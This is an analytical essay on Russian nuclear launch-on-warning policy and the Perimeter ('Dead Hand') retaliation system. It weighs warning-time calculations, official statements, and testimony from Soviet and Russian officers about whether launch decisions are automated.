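A rough calculation shows how much time each kind of weapon would leave for a decision to launch on warning. It uses these assumptions, which are round figures rather than Russian data:

- A land-based missile from the United States takes 30 minutes to reach Russia, and a submarine-launched missile from the North Atlantic takes 15. These are the two ends of the range for strategic missiles in the Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015).
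- A cruise missile flies at 800 kilometres an hour. From the nearest point on Ukraine's border to Moscow, about 450 kilometres, it takes 34 minutes.
- A satellite reports a ballistic missile two minutes after launch. Radar alone picks up the land-based missile 15 minutes before impact and the submarine-launched one 10 minutes before.
- Staff need three minutes to check the alarm and two to connect the leaders. Sending the order and launching the missiles takes another five. These tasks use ten minutes in all.

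The cruise missile figure roughly matches wartime experience. Ukrainian monitoring channels quoted in *Take-off of 8 Tu-95MS aircraft from "Olenya" airfield spotted* estimated that Russian cruise missiles would take 30 to 40 minutes to fly from the Volgograd region to Ukrainian airspace.

| Weapon and first detection | Flight time (minutes) | Left when first seen | Left for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
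| Land-based missile, seen by satellite | 30 | 28 | 18 |
| Land-based missile, seen by radar only | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Submarine-launched missile, seen by satellite | 15 | 13 | 3 |
| Submarine-launched missile, seen by radar only | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Cruise missile, seen at the border | 34 | 34 | 24 |
| Cruise missile, first seen 150 km from Moscow | 34 | 11 | 1 |

The satellite rows rest on an assumption favorable to Russia, that leaders would act on satellite data alone. A stricter standard of reliability would leave less time for launch on warning. If "reliable" means that a radar must confirm the satellite's report, the useful time starts when the radar detects the missile, and the radar-only rows apply even with a full set of satellites.

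The pressure to automate assessment is greatest for submarine-launched missiles. If a satellite detects the launch, software that cut the three minutes of checking to a few seconds would increase the time for a decision from three minutes to almost six. If only radar detects the missile, the time would increase from zero to almost three minutes. For a land-based missile detected by satellite, the same software would lengthen an 18-minute window by only a sixth, while removing the people who might notice that the data came from a training program.

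For cruise missiles, more low-altitude radars would gain far more time than a quicker algorithm, because early detection matters much more than fast processing. A missile detected at the border leaves 24 minutes, while one detected only 150 kilometres from Moscow leaves one minute. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes two and a half hours to travel from the border to Moscow, which is long enough for officers to confer by telephone and examine wreckage.

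A hypersonic weapon flying at 6,000 kilometres an hour would cover the 450 kilometres in four and a half minutes. That is less than the assumed time for sending the order and launching, so launch on warning would be impossible even if the assessment were instant. A government worried about such a weapon could delegate the decision in advance, automate the launch, or rely on forces and command posts that would survive the strike.

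These figures matter only if Russia wants to launch before impact. If it intends to absorb the attack before retaliating, its leaders need the warning time only to issue the preliminary command, which does not start anything irreversible.

### Whether Russia plans to launch on warning

Putin gave his fullest public description of a Russian response to warning of attack before either clause was published. At the Valdai Discussion Club in Sochi on 18 October 2018, the moderator asked him to explain an earlier remark about whether the world was any use without Russia. According to Kremlin.ru's transcript, *Meeting of the Valdai International Discussion Club* (2018), Putin replied that Russian doctrine did not provide for a pre-emptive strike and that the concept was a "reciprocal counter strike". This was the Kremlin's translation of *otvetno-vstrechnyi*, the term whose meaning Khromov disputed.

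Putin then said that the early-warning system reports the launch of a strategic missile and the area it came from, tracks its trajectory, and calculates where the warhead would fall. He said Russia would strike back only when it knew for certain that it was under attack, "and this takes a few seconds to understand". He added that Russians would go to paradise as martyrs, while the aggressors would "simply perish" without time to repent.

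The sequence he described is launch on warning, because Russia responds when it detects the enemy's missiles in flight, without waiting for them to explode. In later remarks reported by TASS, he again spoke of hundreds of Russian missiles in the air from the moment of detection. Yet in Sochi he said that Russia seemed to be sitting and waiting for someone to use nuclear weapons against it, which would fit a policy of absorbing a first strike before responding.

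The "few seconds" cannot include a check by the General Staff and a conference call. Putin was probably describing the equipment's part of the process, since a computer might estimate a trajectory that quickly. The phrase is poor evidence of automatic launch, particularly as he was also speaking loosely about policy. Arms Control Wonk's *Weapons of Last Resort* compared the remarks with the military doctrine then in force. Putin had left out that the doctrine also allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack that threatened the state's existence.

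Podvig took up the question six months later in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Does Russia have a launch-on-warning posture* (2019). He wrote that "we don't really know" whether present-day Russia has such a posture. He accepted that the scenario Putin described looked like launch on warning, but advised skepticism because heavy spending on new radars had not changed Russia's geography. When a reader asked whether a Soviet leader could have skipped the preliminary command and ordered an immediate launch, Podvig replied that this was not possible.

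A country may also want to be seen to have an option it does not intend to rely on. In his notes on Podvig's book, Khromov explained that the Soviet Union preferred to ride out an attack before retaliating because the requirements were easier to meet and it had more time to decide. Combining this with a faster response made an attacker less confident of the result. Podvig suggests in his 2025 paper that Moscow may have included the warning clauses for the same reason, to add to an attacker's uncertainty.

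Other evidence suggests a larger role for launch on warning. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015) urged the American and Russian presidents to abandon the concept together and to stop exercising it. Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, probably would not have made this appeal unless he thought Russia's forces had such plans. *How to Avert a Nuclear War*, from the same year, observed that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had ever explicitly committed itself to retaliating only after an attack. However, it also noted an emphasis on mobile missiles, which suit a force that expects to be hit first.

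Past alarms give some support to Podvig's view. In January 1995 the radar at Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula, detected a large Norwegian research rocket and apparently raised an alarm. President Boris Yeltsin claimed the next day to have used his nuclear briefcase, but Podvig found no disinterested source to confirm this and some evidence that aides had only demonstrated the terminal to him afterwards. Nobody issued the preliminary command in any of the accounts. The 1978 training alarm did not start the launch procedure either, even though a simulated attack was minutes from impact. But these were peacetime alarms that staff had good reason to doubt, so they are weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis in which leaders already expected an attack.

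Russia probably has the technical means to launch on warning, and it certainly wants other governments to believe that it might. There is no good public evidence that its plans depend on doing so. The published clauses don't settle the question, because they fit a force built to launch on warning as well as they fit one built to ride out an attack, whose leaders want to keep opponents uncertain.

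### A lower threshold or a clearer warning

Many Western observers concluded that the revision lowered the threshold for nuclear use. ABC News' *Putin lowers threshold of nuclear response* reported after the September preview that the changes appeared to lower it significantly. Taranov (2024), in *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine, Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the Kremlin had lowered it deliberately to spread fear of escalation among Ukraine's Western partners. The new warning clause supports the view that the threshold is lower. Before November 2024, a conventional air attack could justify nuclear use if it threatened the state's existence or its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Now, at least on the broad reading, a large attack that enters Russian airspace could be enough.

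Russian specialists mostly agreed that the policy lowered the threshold for nuclear use but disagreed that this was dangerous. Dmitry Stefanovich, of the IMEMO research institute, thought that lowering the threshold was unlikely to help in itself, but that the revised policy might be stabilizing at a time of acute confrontation and collapsing arms control. Krivolapov found the policy's detail reassuring. He argued that by listing its conditions, Moscow was telling opponents that it would not use nuclear weapons in other circumstances and that it was confident it could retaliate whatever happened. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, also thought that clearer red lines removed some uncertainty, but he warned that no free rungs remained on the "escalation ladder".

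The argument that the policy is stabilizing depends on opponents knowing the threshold for nuclear use. They can make a reasonable guess for ballistic missiles but not for a "massed" launch, a term whose meaning Krivolapov himself left to the leadership. Prokhor Tebin, another contributor to the collection, praised the remaining ambiguity because it complicated an opponent's planning and gave Russia's leaders more flexibility. The ambiguity may make an opponent more cautious, as Tebin hoped, but an opponent may also cross the threshold without knowing it.

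Grajewski doubts that the text changes much in either direction. She describes the new clause as a launch-on-warning condition linked to Putin's long-standing fear of a strike on the leadership, but expects that he would not parse the clauses when making a real decision. She also thinks it quite possible that the secret policies in force before 2020 contained language similar to the 2024 revisions, in which case Moscow may only have made an existing threshold public.

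### The clause and the drone raids

Kozyulin remarked that recent events could already have served as a pretext under the new clause. Since its adoption, Ukraine has given Russia many more. Russia's Defence Ministry claimed to have shot down 337 Ukrainian drones on the night of 10–11 March 2025, including 91 over the Moscow region. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although on an ordinary reading the raid had every element of item (e): the weapons were of a listed type, there were hundreds of them, they had crossed the border, and the government trusted its information enough to publish a count.

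The older clause was similarly tested on 19 November, the day the 2024 edition took effect, when Ukraine fired ATACMS short-range ballistic missiles at the Bryansk region. Russia presumably had reliable information about ballistic missiles attacking its territory. Two days later, it fired a new missile at Ukraine, the Oreshnik, which can carry nuclear warheads but did not carry any in that attack.

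Putin has continued to issue separate warnings about such attacks. In October 2025 he warned that supplying Ukraine with American Tomahawk cruise missiles would be a dangerous new escalation, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Bullish Putin lays out vision for multipolar world* (2025). In the late summer of 2026 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told airlines to expect drones in Russia's airspace and said that its skies would in effect be closed. Speaking in Bishkek on 1 September, Putin called this "a bid for state terrorism" and promised that Russia would find a way to respond, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin denies reports of impending mobilisation* (2026).

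Several explanations fit this restraint. The leadership may reserve "massed" for something much larger, or for an attack by NATO. It may apply the narrow reading, under which drones aimed at refineries and airfields do not critically threaten the state. Or it may accept that the condition was met but have decided not to use the permission the text gives it. The raids are not enough to determine which explanation is right, and they are a poor guide to how Moscow would respond to several hundred cruise missiles coming from NATO territory.

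Large cross-border drone attacks on Russia count against the idea that it has a system that launches nuclear weapons automatically when the clause's literal terms are met. The clause would have allowed such a system to fire on 11 March 2025, or on any other night when hundreds of drones crossed the border. It would not have allowed a launch during the attack on the bomber bases on 1 June 2025, because those drones took off inside Russia.

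## Fear of a strike on the leadership as Russia's stated reason

Russia's leaders can use the warning clauses only if they live long enough to receive a warning and act on it. For more than forty years, Soviet and Russian officials have argued that an enemy might kill the leadership before then in a decapitation strike, using fast missiles based close to Russia. Western writers often cite this fear to explain Perimeter, but the officials have mostly cited it for other purposes, above all to oppose American missile deployments.

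### The Pershing II and the war scare of 1983

In December 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe, including Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany. On 11 January 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told the West German politician Hans-Jochen Vogel that the Pershing II could "fly to our territory in close to six minutes", compared with thirty for missiles from the American continent. The National Security Archive (2018), a research institute at George Washington University, summarized the Soviet record of this talk.

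Andropov gave six minutes as the flight time to Soviet territory, but later accounts, such as Jones's *The 1983 War Scare* (2013), often give it as the time to Moscow. Moscow is roughly 2,000 kilometres from the West German bases, so the missile would have had to average 20,000 kilometres an hour to reach it in six minutes, about twice what a ballistic missile normally averages over that distance. Ten minutes would be more realistic. The United States gave the missile's range as 1,800 kilometres, which put Moscow just out of reach, but Soviet specialists estimated 2,500.

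At a Warsaw Pact meeting in Berlin in October 1983, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, told his colleagues that he saw the American missiles "as means for a first strike, the 'decapitation strike'". Vitalii Kataev, a defence adviser in the Communist Party's Central Committee, later explained to American interviewers that the Pershing II could not reach most Soviet missiles, so he thought its only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. This inference depends on the Soviet estimate of the missile's range, because if the American figure was right, the missile could not reach the leadership either.

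Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since 1981. In a secret speech on 25 March that year, Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their objective was to detect any enemy preparations for a nuclear strike, although there was no evidence that NATO intended one. The effort became known as Operation RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". By February 1983, KGB stations abroad had orders to find out where Western governments would evacuate their leaders, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, was sceptical and wrote in 1984 of the problem of not being deceived by faulty indicators.

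From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that simulated the transition from conventional to nuclear war. Viktor Yesin, a Strategic Missile Forces officer who would speak publicly about Perimeter in 2018, recalled that his forces went on combat alert. He was confident that the chief of the General Staff was in the protected central command post at the height of the exercise. Yesin also said that he and his colleagues knew it was an exercise but could not fully exclude a real strike. The National Security Archive found no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent.

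Soviet officials interviewed around the end of the Cold War disagreed about how frightened they had been. Kataev remembered a "pre-wartime period" in which his department organized night shifts so that someone was always on duty. Andrian Danilevich, a senior military strategist, recalled frightening situations but said the General Staff had not sensed an immediate threat, and he suspected the KGB of exaggerating what it did not understand. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who later headed the General Staff, had not felt an immediate threat either, though he had believed that the United States might start a war.

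The war scare may have strengthened the case for putting Perimeter on duty, but it cannot have inspired the design. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* summarizes a *Wired* article, based on an interview with Yarynich, that linked the system to a Soviet belief that President Ronald Reagan was not afraid to start a nuclear war. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* quotes the article's writer, Nicholas Thompson, as insisting that the Soviets "really did fear" an American nuclear strike. But Perimeter dates from 1974, and its flight trials ended some twenty months before the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany.

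### Flight times and disarming strikes since 2021

Putin raised missile flight times again in the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. At an investment forum in Moscow on 30 November 2021, he said that missiles based in Ukraine would reach Moscow in 7 to 10 minutes, or five if they were hypersonic. He said Russia would then have to create something similar to use against those who threatened it, according to Press TV's *Putin warns US, NATO against crossing Russia's red lines in Ukraine* (2021). TASS's *Putin warns about threat of deploying US missile systems in Ukraine* reports that he gave the same times to the Defence Ministry's board on 21 December.

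To reach Moscow in these times from the nearest point on Ukraine's border, a missile would have to fly at 2,700 to 3,900 kilometres an hour, or 5,400 for the hypersonic weapon. A short-range ballistic missile could fly that fast, but an ordinary cruise missile could not. Missiles this fast would hit Moscow before Russia could launch on warning.

The missiles in Ukraine were hypothetical, and by the Kremlin's account, President Joe Biden told Putin on 30 December 2021 that Washington did not intend to place offensive strike weapons there. Putin was then pressing the West for security guarantees. TASS reported that he told the December meeting his proposals were not an ultimatum, but threatened "adequate military-technical measures" if the West continued its policy.

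In Bishkek on 9 December 2022, a year after discussing where American missiles might be based, Putin accused the United States of developing a "disarming strike", an attack that removes an opponent's ability to retaliate. According to TASS's *Russia may borrow US idea of disarming strike*, he described it as using modern high-tech weapons to incapacitate command and control centres. He contrasted this with Russia's strategy of striking in response, in remarks that Ukrainska Pravda's *Putin suggests adding preventive nuclear strike to Russian military doctrine* (2022) quotes at greater length.

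The Independent linked his remarks to a long-standing Kremlin concern about Conventional Prompt Global Strike, an American effort to develop non-nuclear weapons that can hit targets anywhere in the world within an hour. In theory, such weapons would let the United States attack Russia's command posts without using nuclear weapons first.

Putin suggested that Russia might adopt the American idea of a pre-emptive strike, and did not conclude that it needed automatic retaliation. He claimed that Russia already had hypersonic weapons capable of a disarming strike. He was answering a reporter who had asked him to clarify what he had said about nuclear use earlier that week, according to AFP's *Putin says Russia could adopt preemptive strike concept* (2022). Soviet commanders had also considered striking first. General Valentin Varennikov, who served on the General Staff, wrote in his memoirs that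 the Zapad-83 exercise rehearsed a pre-emptive strike, to be launched on reliable information that an adversary's leaders had decided on a surprise attack.

In July 2024 the United States and Germany announced that American forces would begin deploying long-range missiles, including Tomahawk cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons still in development, in Germany in 2026. At the navy parade in St Petersburg on 28 July, Putin said the missiles could reach targets in Russia in about ten minutes and compared the plan to the Pershing II deployment. He threatened to end Russia's moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles if the plan went ahead. In December he again warned that he might lift Russia's self-imposed limits on short- and medium-range missiles, GZERO Media's *Putin threatens NATO and Ukraine yet again* reported.

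In a joint statement on global strategic stability on 8 May 2025, Russia and China called Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a missile shield over the United States, deeply destabilizing. Most of their criticism had little to do with decapitation, because a shield might stop the few missiles that survive a first strike even if the order to launch them arrives. But the two governments also objected to American plans to destroy missiles before launch, along with the infrastructure that supports their use, which could include command posts.

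Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence studies at Norway's military staff college, linked Russia's bunkers to the American strikes on Iran; the link did not come from a Russian official. He pointed out that American bunker-busting bombs had damaged deeply buried Iranian sites. He argued that Russia would have to dig deeper to protect Object 1335, according to Digi24's *Obiectul 1335 de sub Muntele Apocalipsei*, a Romanian account of the 2026 investigation of the post. The strikes may be a reason to dig further, but they cannot explain why the Defence Ministry began ordering large quantities of building material for the site in 2018.

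### From decapitation to a launch without leaders

The argument from this fear to automated retaliation runs as follows:

1. An attack could kill Russia's leaders, or cut them off, before they give an order.
2. Even if they give one, it may not reach the missiles, because the attack also destroys command posts and radio links.
3. An enemy who expects this may believe that it can strike first without suffering retaliation.
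4. The missiles must therefore be able to receive a valid order even when the leaders can no longer send one.

The second premise is an argument for communications that can survive an attack, such as buried antennas, airborne relays and command missiles. All of these deliver an order that someone has already given. Transmission was fast enough. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Missile Forces, told American interviewers that a launch decision took 13 seconds to reach every launch site in the Soviet Union. He presumably meant when the communication links were intact, and an attacker would try to cut them.

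The loss of the leadership is a harder problem than the loss of communications, because better radio links are useless if nobody is alive to give an order. A government can move its leaders into bunkers and aircraft, name successors, or authorize officers in advance, as Russia does at its reserve command posts. Britain also relies on people, with each prime minister writing letters that tell the commanders of its missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

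None of the four steps requires a machine to decide. That requirement follows only if one assumes that the officers at the reserve posts would also be dead, or would be too slow or unwilling to launch.

An attack that destroyed a command post and killed everyone in it would probably destroy the equipment too. The equipment would keep working after the crew died only in special cases, such as a ventilation failure. More command posts in more places, including some in the air, would be better protection than automation.

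A slow response matters less than the short flight times suggest. A missile that reaches Moscow in seven minutes leaves the people there little time to act, but missiles in Siberia could still be launched later. Kataev reasoned that the Pershing II threatened the leadership because it could not reach most Soviet missiles. Officers in the Urals would still have missiles to launch after Moscow was destroyed. They would be under severe time pressure only if a larger attack on the missile fields were already on its way, or if Russia insisted on launching before the first warhead landed.

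Of the three, only unwillingness gives a planner a strong reason to prefer a machine. An enemy might hope that officers who had lost contact with Moscow would hesitate to kill millions of people. But the ability to hesitate is also a safeguard, and *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) describes the person at this point as the last protection against a mistaken nuclear strike. Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of Putin, founded the Dossier Center, one of the three outlets that investigated Object 1335. A government that automates the launch to remove this hesitation is guarding against its own officers, and it could worry about them even if it did not fear a strike on its leadership.

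According to Podvig, supporters of a Soviet proposal for automatic retaliation wanted to switch the system to automatic only in a crisis, presumably by issuing the preliminary command early and telling the adversary about it. The proposal was therefore more limited than the popular image of a machine that is always on. Telling the adversary was important because a secret system cannot deter anyone. A document from the time contains a complaint that the idea was not receiving enough attention.

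The existing arrangement also does not cover the danger Putin described in 2022. A disarming strike with conventional weapons would not cause the nuclear explosions that a reserve post must confirm before it can launch. Officers at the post could lose all contact with Moscow and still have no authority to launch, and a machine that followed the same rules would not launch either. The infrastructure clause in the Basic Principles does not solve this problem, because it leaves the decision to the president, who might be killed in the strike. Russia may have secret rules that cover this case, but there is no public evidence of them.

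### Fear, bargaining or ordinary planning

In March 1984 Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow, Arthur Hartman, whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or whether their complaints were just propaganda. No record of Hartman's answer has turned up, but Jones concludes from the documents that the answer was "both". American intelligence officials were divided. John McMahon, the CIA's acting director, wrote in early 1984 that Soviet leaders had previously used international tension to mobilize their population. In a later study, the CIA historian Benjamin Fischer judged that Soviet fears of a pre-emptive nuclear strike, "while exaggerated, were scarcely insane".

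The audience for a statement is one guide to its sincerity. Andropov's 1981 speech to the KGB was secret, so it could not have been meant to influence Western opinion, and it led to a large and expensive intelligence effort. Sergei Tarasenko, a senior Foreign Ministry official, recalled seeing an internal KGB paper that warned of a surgical American strike on Soviet command centres. These are better evidence of real fear than Andropov's talk with Vogel, who was his party's candidate for chancellor in an election less than two months away. Ustinov's remark in Berlin falls in between, because he made it behind closed doors but to allies whose support he wanted against the deployment.

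There is no comparable secret record for Putin. His public statements fit the bargaining explanation well, because he brought up missile flight times in 2021 while demanding security guarantees and in 2024 while trying to stop the German deployment. His remarks in Bishkek came days after he had promised not to brandish nuclear weapons. Russia Matters' *Russia Analytical Report, Dec. 5-12, 2022* (2022) includes an analyst's view that such swings could be a ploy to keep the West off balance without antagonizing China. The timing shows that Putin found the fear useful, but he may also feel it.

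A government can plan for the loss of its leaders without being unusually fearful. At three in the morning on 9 November 1979, a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, to report that some 250 Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The report was a false alarm, but Brzezinski knew when he heard it that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The United States had airborne command posts and, until 1991, rockets of its own that could broadcast launch orders in flight. Ordinary planning also explains why successive Soviet and Russian governments maintained their system through periods of both hostility and good relations with Washington.

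The disagreement resurfaced in September 2026, when Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) described the building work at Kosvinsky. Andy Weber, who oversaw nuclear defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Barack Obama, saw the work as a sign that Russia had reactivated Perimeter. According to Christensen's *Afsløring af dommedagsplan* (2026), he called Putin "very paranoid" about decapitation strikes and said he always had been. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear arms control specialist at Stanford University, also thought Russia was probably bringing the Dead Hand back into service, and believed several American capabilities worried Moscow.

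Podvig rejected both the idea of a revival and the word "paranoia". He wrote on 30 September that a command system able to survive an attack is "a normal and even essential part of nuclear force operations". He had already argued in The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) that there was no revival, because nobody had ever switched the system off.

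His objection to "paranoia" is persuasive about the building work, since a state with no special fear of the United States would also need to renovate a command post designed in the 1980s. Lewis could still be right, because new American weapons could have made Moscow spend more, or sooner, on a facility it would have kept anyway. Orders for cement and cable cannot establish Russia's motive, and the Kremlin has not offered an explanation. Its spokesman, Peskov, did not reply when the journalists sent him their findings, according to Watson's *«Poutine est parano»*, a Swiss account of the investigation. Weber suggested that the records may have been left accessible in public databases deliberately. If so, Moscow wanted foreign governments to know about the work, which would be consistent with trying to deter a decapitation strike, whether or not Putin expects one.

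Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine who also served in Moscow, thinks Perimeter may make a hasty launch less likely. Leaders who are sure that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to act in panic on an uncertain warning. But he told the investigators that a reference to an updated "automation system" made him nervous.

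## What officers and developers have said about Perimeter

The reference to an updated "automation system" that made Pifer nervous came from Viktor Khalin, a retired Russian major general who helped develop Perimeter. He is one of a few insiders from the Soviet and Russian missile forces who have described the system in public. They agree on what the command missiles do but disagree on whether the equipment that launches them has ever been able to work without an officer's decision. Several do not address that question.

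### Blair's disclosure and Yarynich's correction

Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command and former Minuteman missile launch officer, made Perimeter public in October 1993 in a *New York Times* article headed "Russia's Doomsday Machine". Blair had no direct access to Soviet equipment. According to Khodorkovsky, his source was Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command and control. Jeffrey Lewis recalled that part of the American intelligence community had not wanted to believe that such a semi-automated system existed, the Ukrainian news site Glavcom (2026) reported.

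Yarynich gave his account in the same newspaper in February 1994, under the title "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch". He agreed that part of the system was automatic, because missiles in their silos would respond to a command missile's signal without human action. But he insisted that people in a protected command post made the final decision, and that the command missiles would launch only on their order.

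Later descriptions often left unclear whether Perimeter automated the decision or the delivery of the order. For example, *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*, a survey of the public sources in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, cites one American organization that calls Perimeter "semi-automatic" and an archived report that describes "quasi-automatic retaliation".

Yarynich was well placed to know how the Soviet system worked, but he also had reasons to stress its human element. He wanted the nuclear powers to be more open with one another about their command systems, and having helped to build this one, he would not have liked to see it called a doomsday machine. He was also proud of its purpose, and Adevărul quotes him as saying that Perimeter guaranteed unavoidable retaliation whatever happened. This is consistent with his point about the officers, since a crew that survives in a hardened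 post can also make retaliation very likely. However, he knew the Soviet system and could not vouch for equipment that Russia designed after 2005.

### The 1985 memorandum

The best support for Yarynich comes from a 1985 memorandum by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the department of the Communist Party's Central Committee responsible for the defence industry. Belyakov, who was not writing for foreign readers, complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had not received enough attention. Podvig analysed the memorandum on his website in 2006.

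The proposal would have worked as follows:

1. In a "threatening period", when nuclear war seemed imminent, the leadership would switch the system to automatic mode.
2. The Soviet government would officially notify the adversary that it had done so.
3. If an attack then came and the system confirmed it, retaliation would follow with no further human decision.

An adversary would have learned from the notice that killing the Soviet leaders could no longer prevent retaliation. The leaders would still have made a decision, but before the attack and without knowing what would happen.

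Belyakov's complaint is good evidence that the Soviet Union was not operating an automatic mode when he wrote it, because he would have had no reason to press for something the forces already used. Perimeter went on duty in January of the same year, so it was not the system he wanted. His position gave him good access to design work, but it may also have given him a motive to promote a project that some design bureau hoped to build. His enthusiasm doesn't show what the General Staff thought of the project, and the memorandum is not evidence of what happened after 1985.

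It is less clear whether the automatic mode was built but never used, or only proposed. In 2006 Podvig wrote, as quoted by The Insider, that the Soviet Union never built an automatic doomsday machine, and that Perimeter, a separate system, "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". But in September 2026 he wrote that the ability to work in automatic mode "existed back in the 1980s as well".

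The two statements are compatible if the earlier one is about the command missiles and the later one is about the whole arrangement for retaliation, because a circuit could apply a reserve post's launch conditions as easily as an officer could. An automatic mode was therefore always possible in principle. But Podvig did not cite a document showing that Soviet engineers had installed one, and a complaint of neglect would also be consistent with a mode that was planned but never installed.

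### The design in which command missiles would launch unless stopped

Perimeter's designers had considered a different kind of automation. The Insider, drawing on Podvig's work, describes a version in which the leadership would activate the system in advance, starting a countdown. If no order to stop arrived before it ended, the command missiles would launch by themselves and broadcast the launch order. The planners abandoned this version because of the risk that nobody could stop the process. In the system that entered service, a command missile launches only when a person at the central command post or a reserve post orders it.

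The enemy jamming that Perimeter was meant to overcome could also have kept a stop order from reaching it. If the leadership had activated the system in a crisis that then eased, and interference or a broken antenna had blocked the stop order, the command missiles would have launched in peacetime. Every silo missile that received their signal could then have launched without any action by its crew.

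With the timer design, silence alone would have caused a launch, whether or not anyone had attacked. The later proposal, from 1985, would have required confirmation of an attack, so a lost connection alone would not have caused a launch, though false sensor readings might have. The arrangement Yarynich described tends to fail by not launching, because nothing happens if the order does not arrive or the officers do not believe their instruments.

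The abandoned design may explain some of the stories about a machine that launches unless someone stops it. A person who had worked on the early plans could have described such a machine accurately without knowing that the planners later dropped it.

### Karakaev in 2011 and Yesin in 2018

In 2011 the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, General Sergei Karakaev, confirmed in an interview with the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter still existed and was on combat duty. In the main passage, quoted by *Adevărul*, he said that if a retaliatory strike became necessary and the order could not reach some of the launchers, Perimeter's missiles could transmit it to them.

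Karakaev had better access than any other witness because he commanded the forces that would receive the signal. He claimed only that Perimeter could deliver an order to launchers that other channels could not reach, which matches the accounts of Yarynich and Podvig. He did not say in this passage who would give the order or what would happen if the leaders were dead. As a serving commander, he had an obvious interest in assuring the Russian public and foreign governments that retaliation would work, but he could have done so without naming Perimeter. His statement is strong evidence that the command missiles were in service in 2011, but it is not evidence for or against an automatic mode.

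Viktor Yesin, who recalled going on alert in 1983, later became chief of staff of the Strategic Missile Forces and retired as a colonel general. In November 2018 he told *Zvezda*, a weekly belonging to the Defence Ministry's media group, that Perimeter was functioning and that Russia had even improved it, but he did not say how. He also cautioned, in a remark that later accounts often leave out, that Russia would have few weapons left by the time Perimeter came into operation, because it could launch only the missiles that had survived the enemy's first strike.

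The timing helps explain his motive. A few weeks earlier, President Trump had announced that the United States would leave the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. Yesin argued that if American missiles returned to Europe, Russia would have to abandon its doctrine of a retaliatory-meeting strike and adopt a pre-emptive one. Perimeter's limits supported that argument, since a system that guaranteed ample retaliation would have made pre-emption unnecessary.

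He therefore had no reason to exaggerate what Perimeter could achieve, which makes his testimony about its condition more credible. But he left his post in the 1990s and may have learned of the improvement second-hand. The improvement could have been new radios, rockets or software.

### The successor command missiles

New rockets are the best documented of these possibilities. The original command missile was based in a silo. According to Khodorkovsky, two mobile versions followed: Gorn, based on the intermediate-range Pioneer missile, and Sirena, based on the Topol (the SS-25). Mobile launchers made the command missiles harder to destroy. Podvig notes that later versions could also send the launch order to mobile missile regiments.

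In December 2019, Deputy Defence Minister Alexei Krivoruchko announced a further version, Sirena-M, based on the newer Yars missile, according to *„Obiectul 1335” sau, pur și simplu, „Mâna moartă a lui Putin*, by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Sirena-M was due in service by 2025. Khodorkovsky and Antena 3 both report the plan, but neither reports that the missiles arrived. The location of the earlier generation is public because Russia and the United States exchanged data on their missiles under arms-control treaties. The last of those treaties expired in February 2026, so outsiders may find the new missiles harder to track.

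The Topol was being retired, which is enough to explain the announcement, because a command missile that shares its engines and launch vehicle with a retired weapon becomes expensive to maintain. The Defence Ministry said in a 2022 press release, reprinted in a veterans' newspaper hosted at rvsn.info (2022), that six of the eight formations with mobile missiles had finished re-equipping and that another would start replacing its Topols with Yars that year.

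Krivoruchko was a serving official describing a procurement plan, so his statement is good evidence that Moscow intended to keep this channel for decades, but a new rocket does not change who may order its launch.

### Khalin on the new control equipment

Khalin's testimony, by contrast, concerns the equipment that would send the command missiles their order. He worked on Perimeter from the 1970s and returned in 2005 to lead development of a new control component. He has written about it in *Veteran-Raketchik* ("Veteran Missileman"), a newspaper for former members of the Strategic Missile Forces.

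Novosti's *PLANINA SUDNJEG DANA*, a Serbian report, attributes to Khalin the claim that Putin signed a secret decree in May 2005 ordering construction of the new component. Antena 3 dates the decree to May 2025, which must be a mistake, since the resulting work ran from 2005 to 2010. The component had passed its tests by 2010 and then went to Object 1335, according to the Ukrainian outlet TSN (2026).

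A poster on the history of the military unit that runs Object 1335 provides some independent support for a decree of this kind. The Dossier Center found the poster, and Podvig published it in translation. It states that construction at the site continues "under decrees of the President of the Russian Federation". This confirms that presidents have issued decrees on the site, but not what the decrees ordered.

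In 2022, twelve years after the tests, Khalin wrote that work was under way at Object 1335 to place Perimeter's automation system on experimental combat duty, The Insider reports. On experimental duty, crews operate new equipment under real conditions before the forces accept it for regular service. Khalin also described what the modernization had added, including mobile command posts and communication channels through space, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua (2026).

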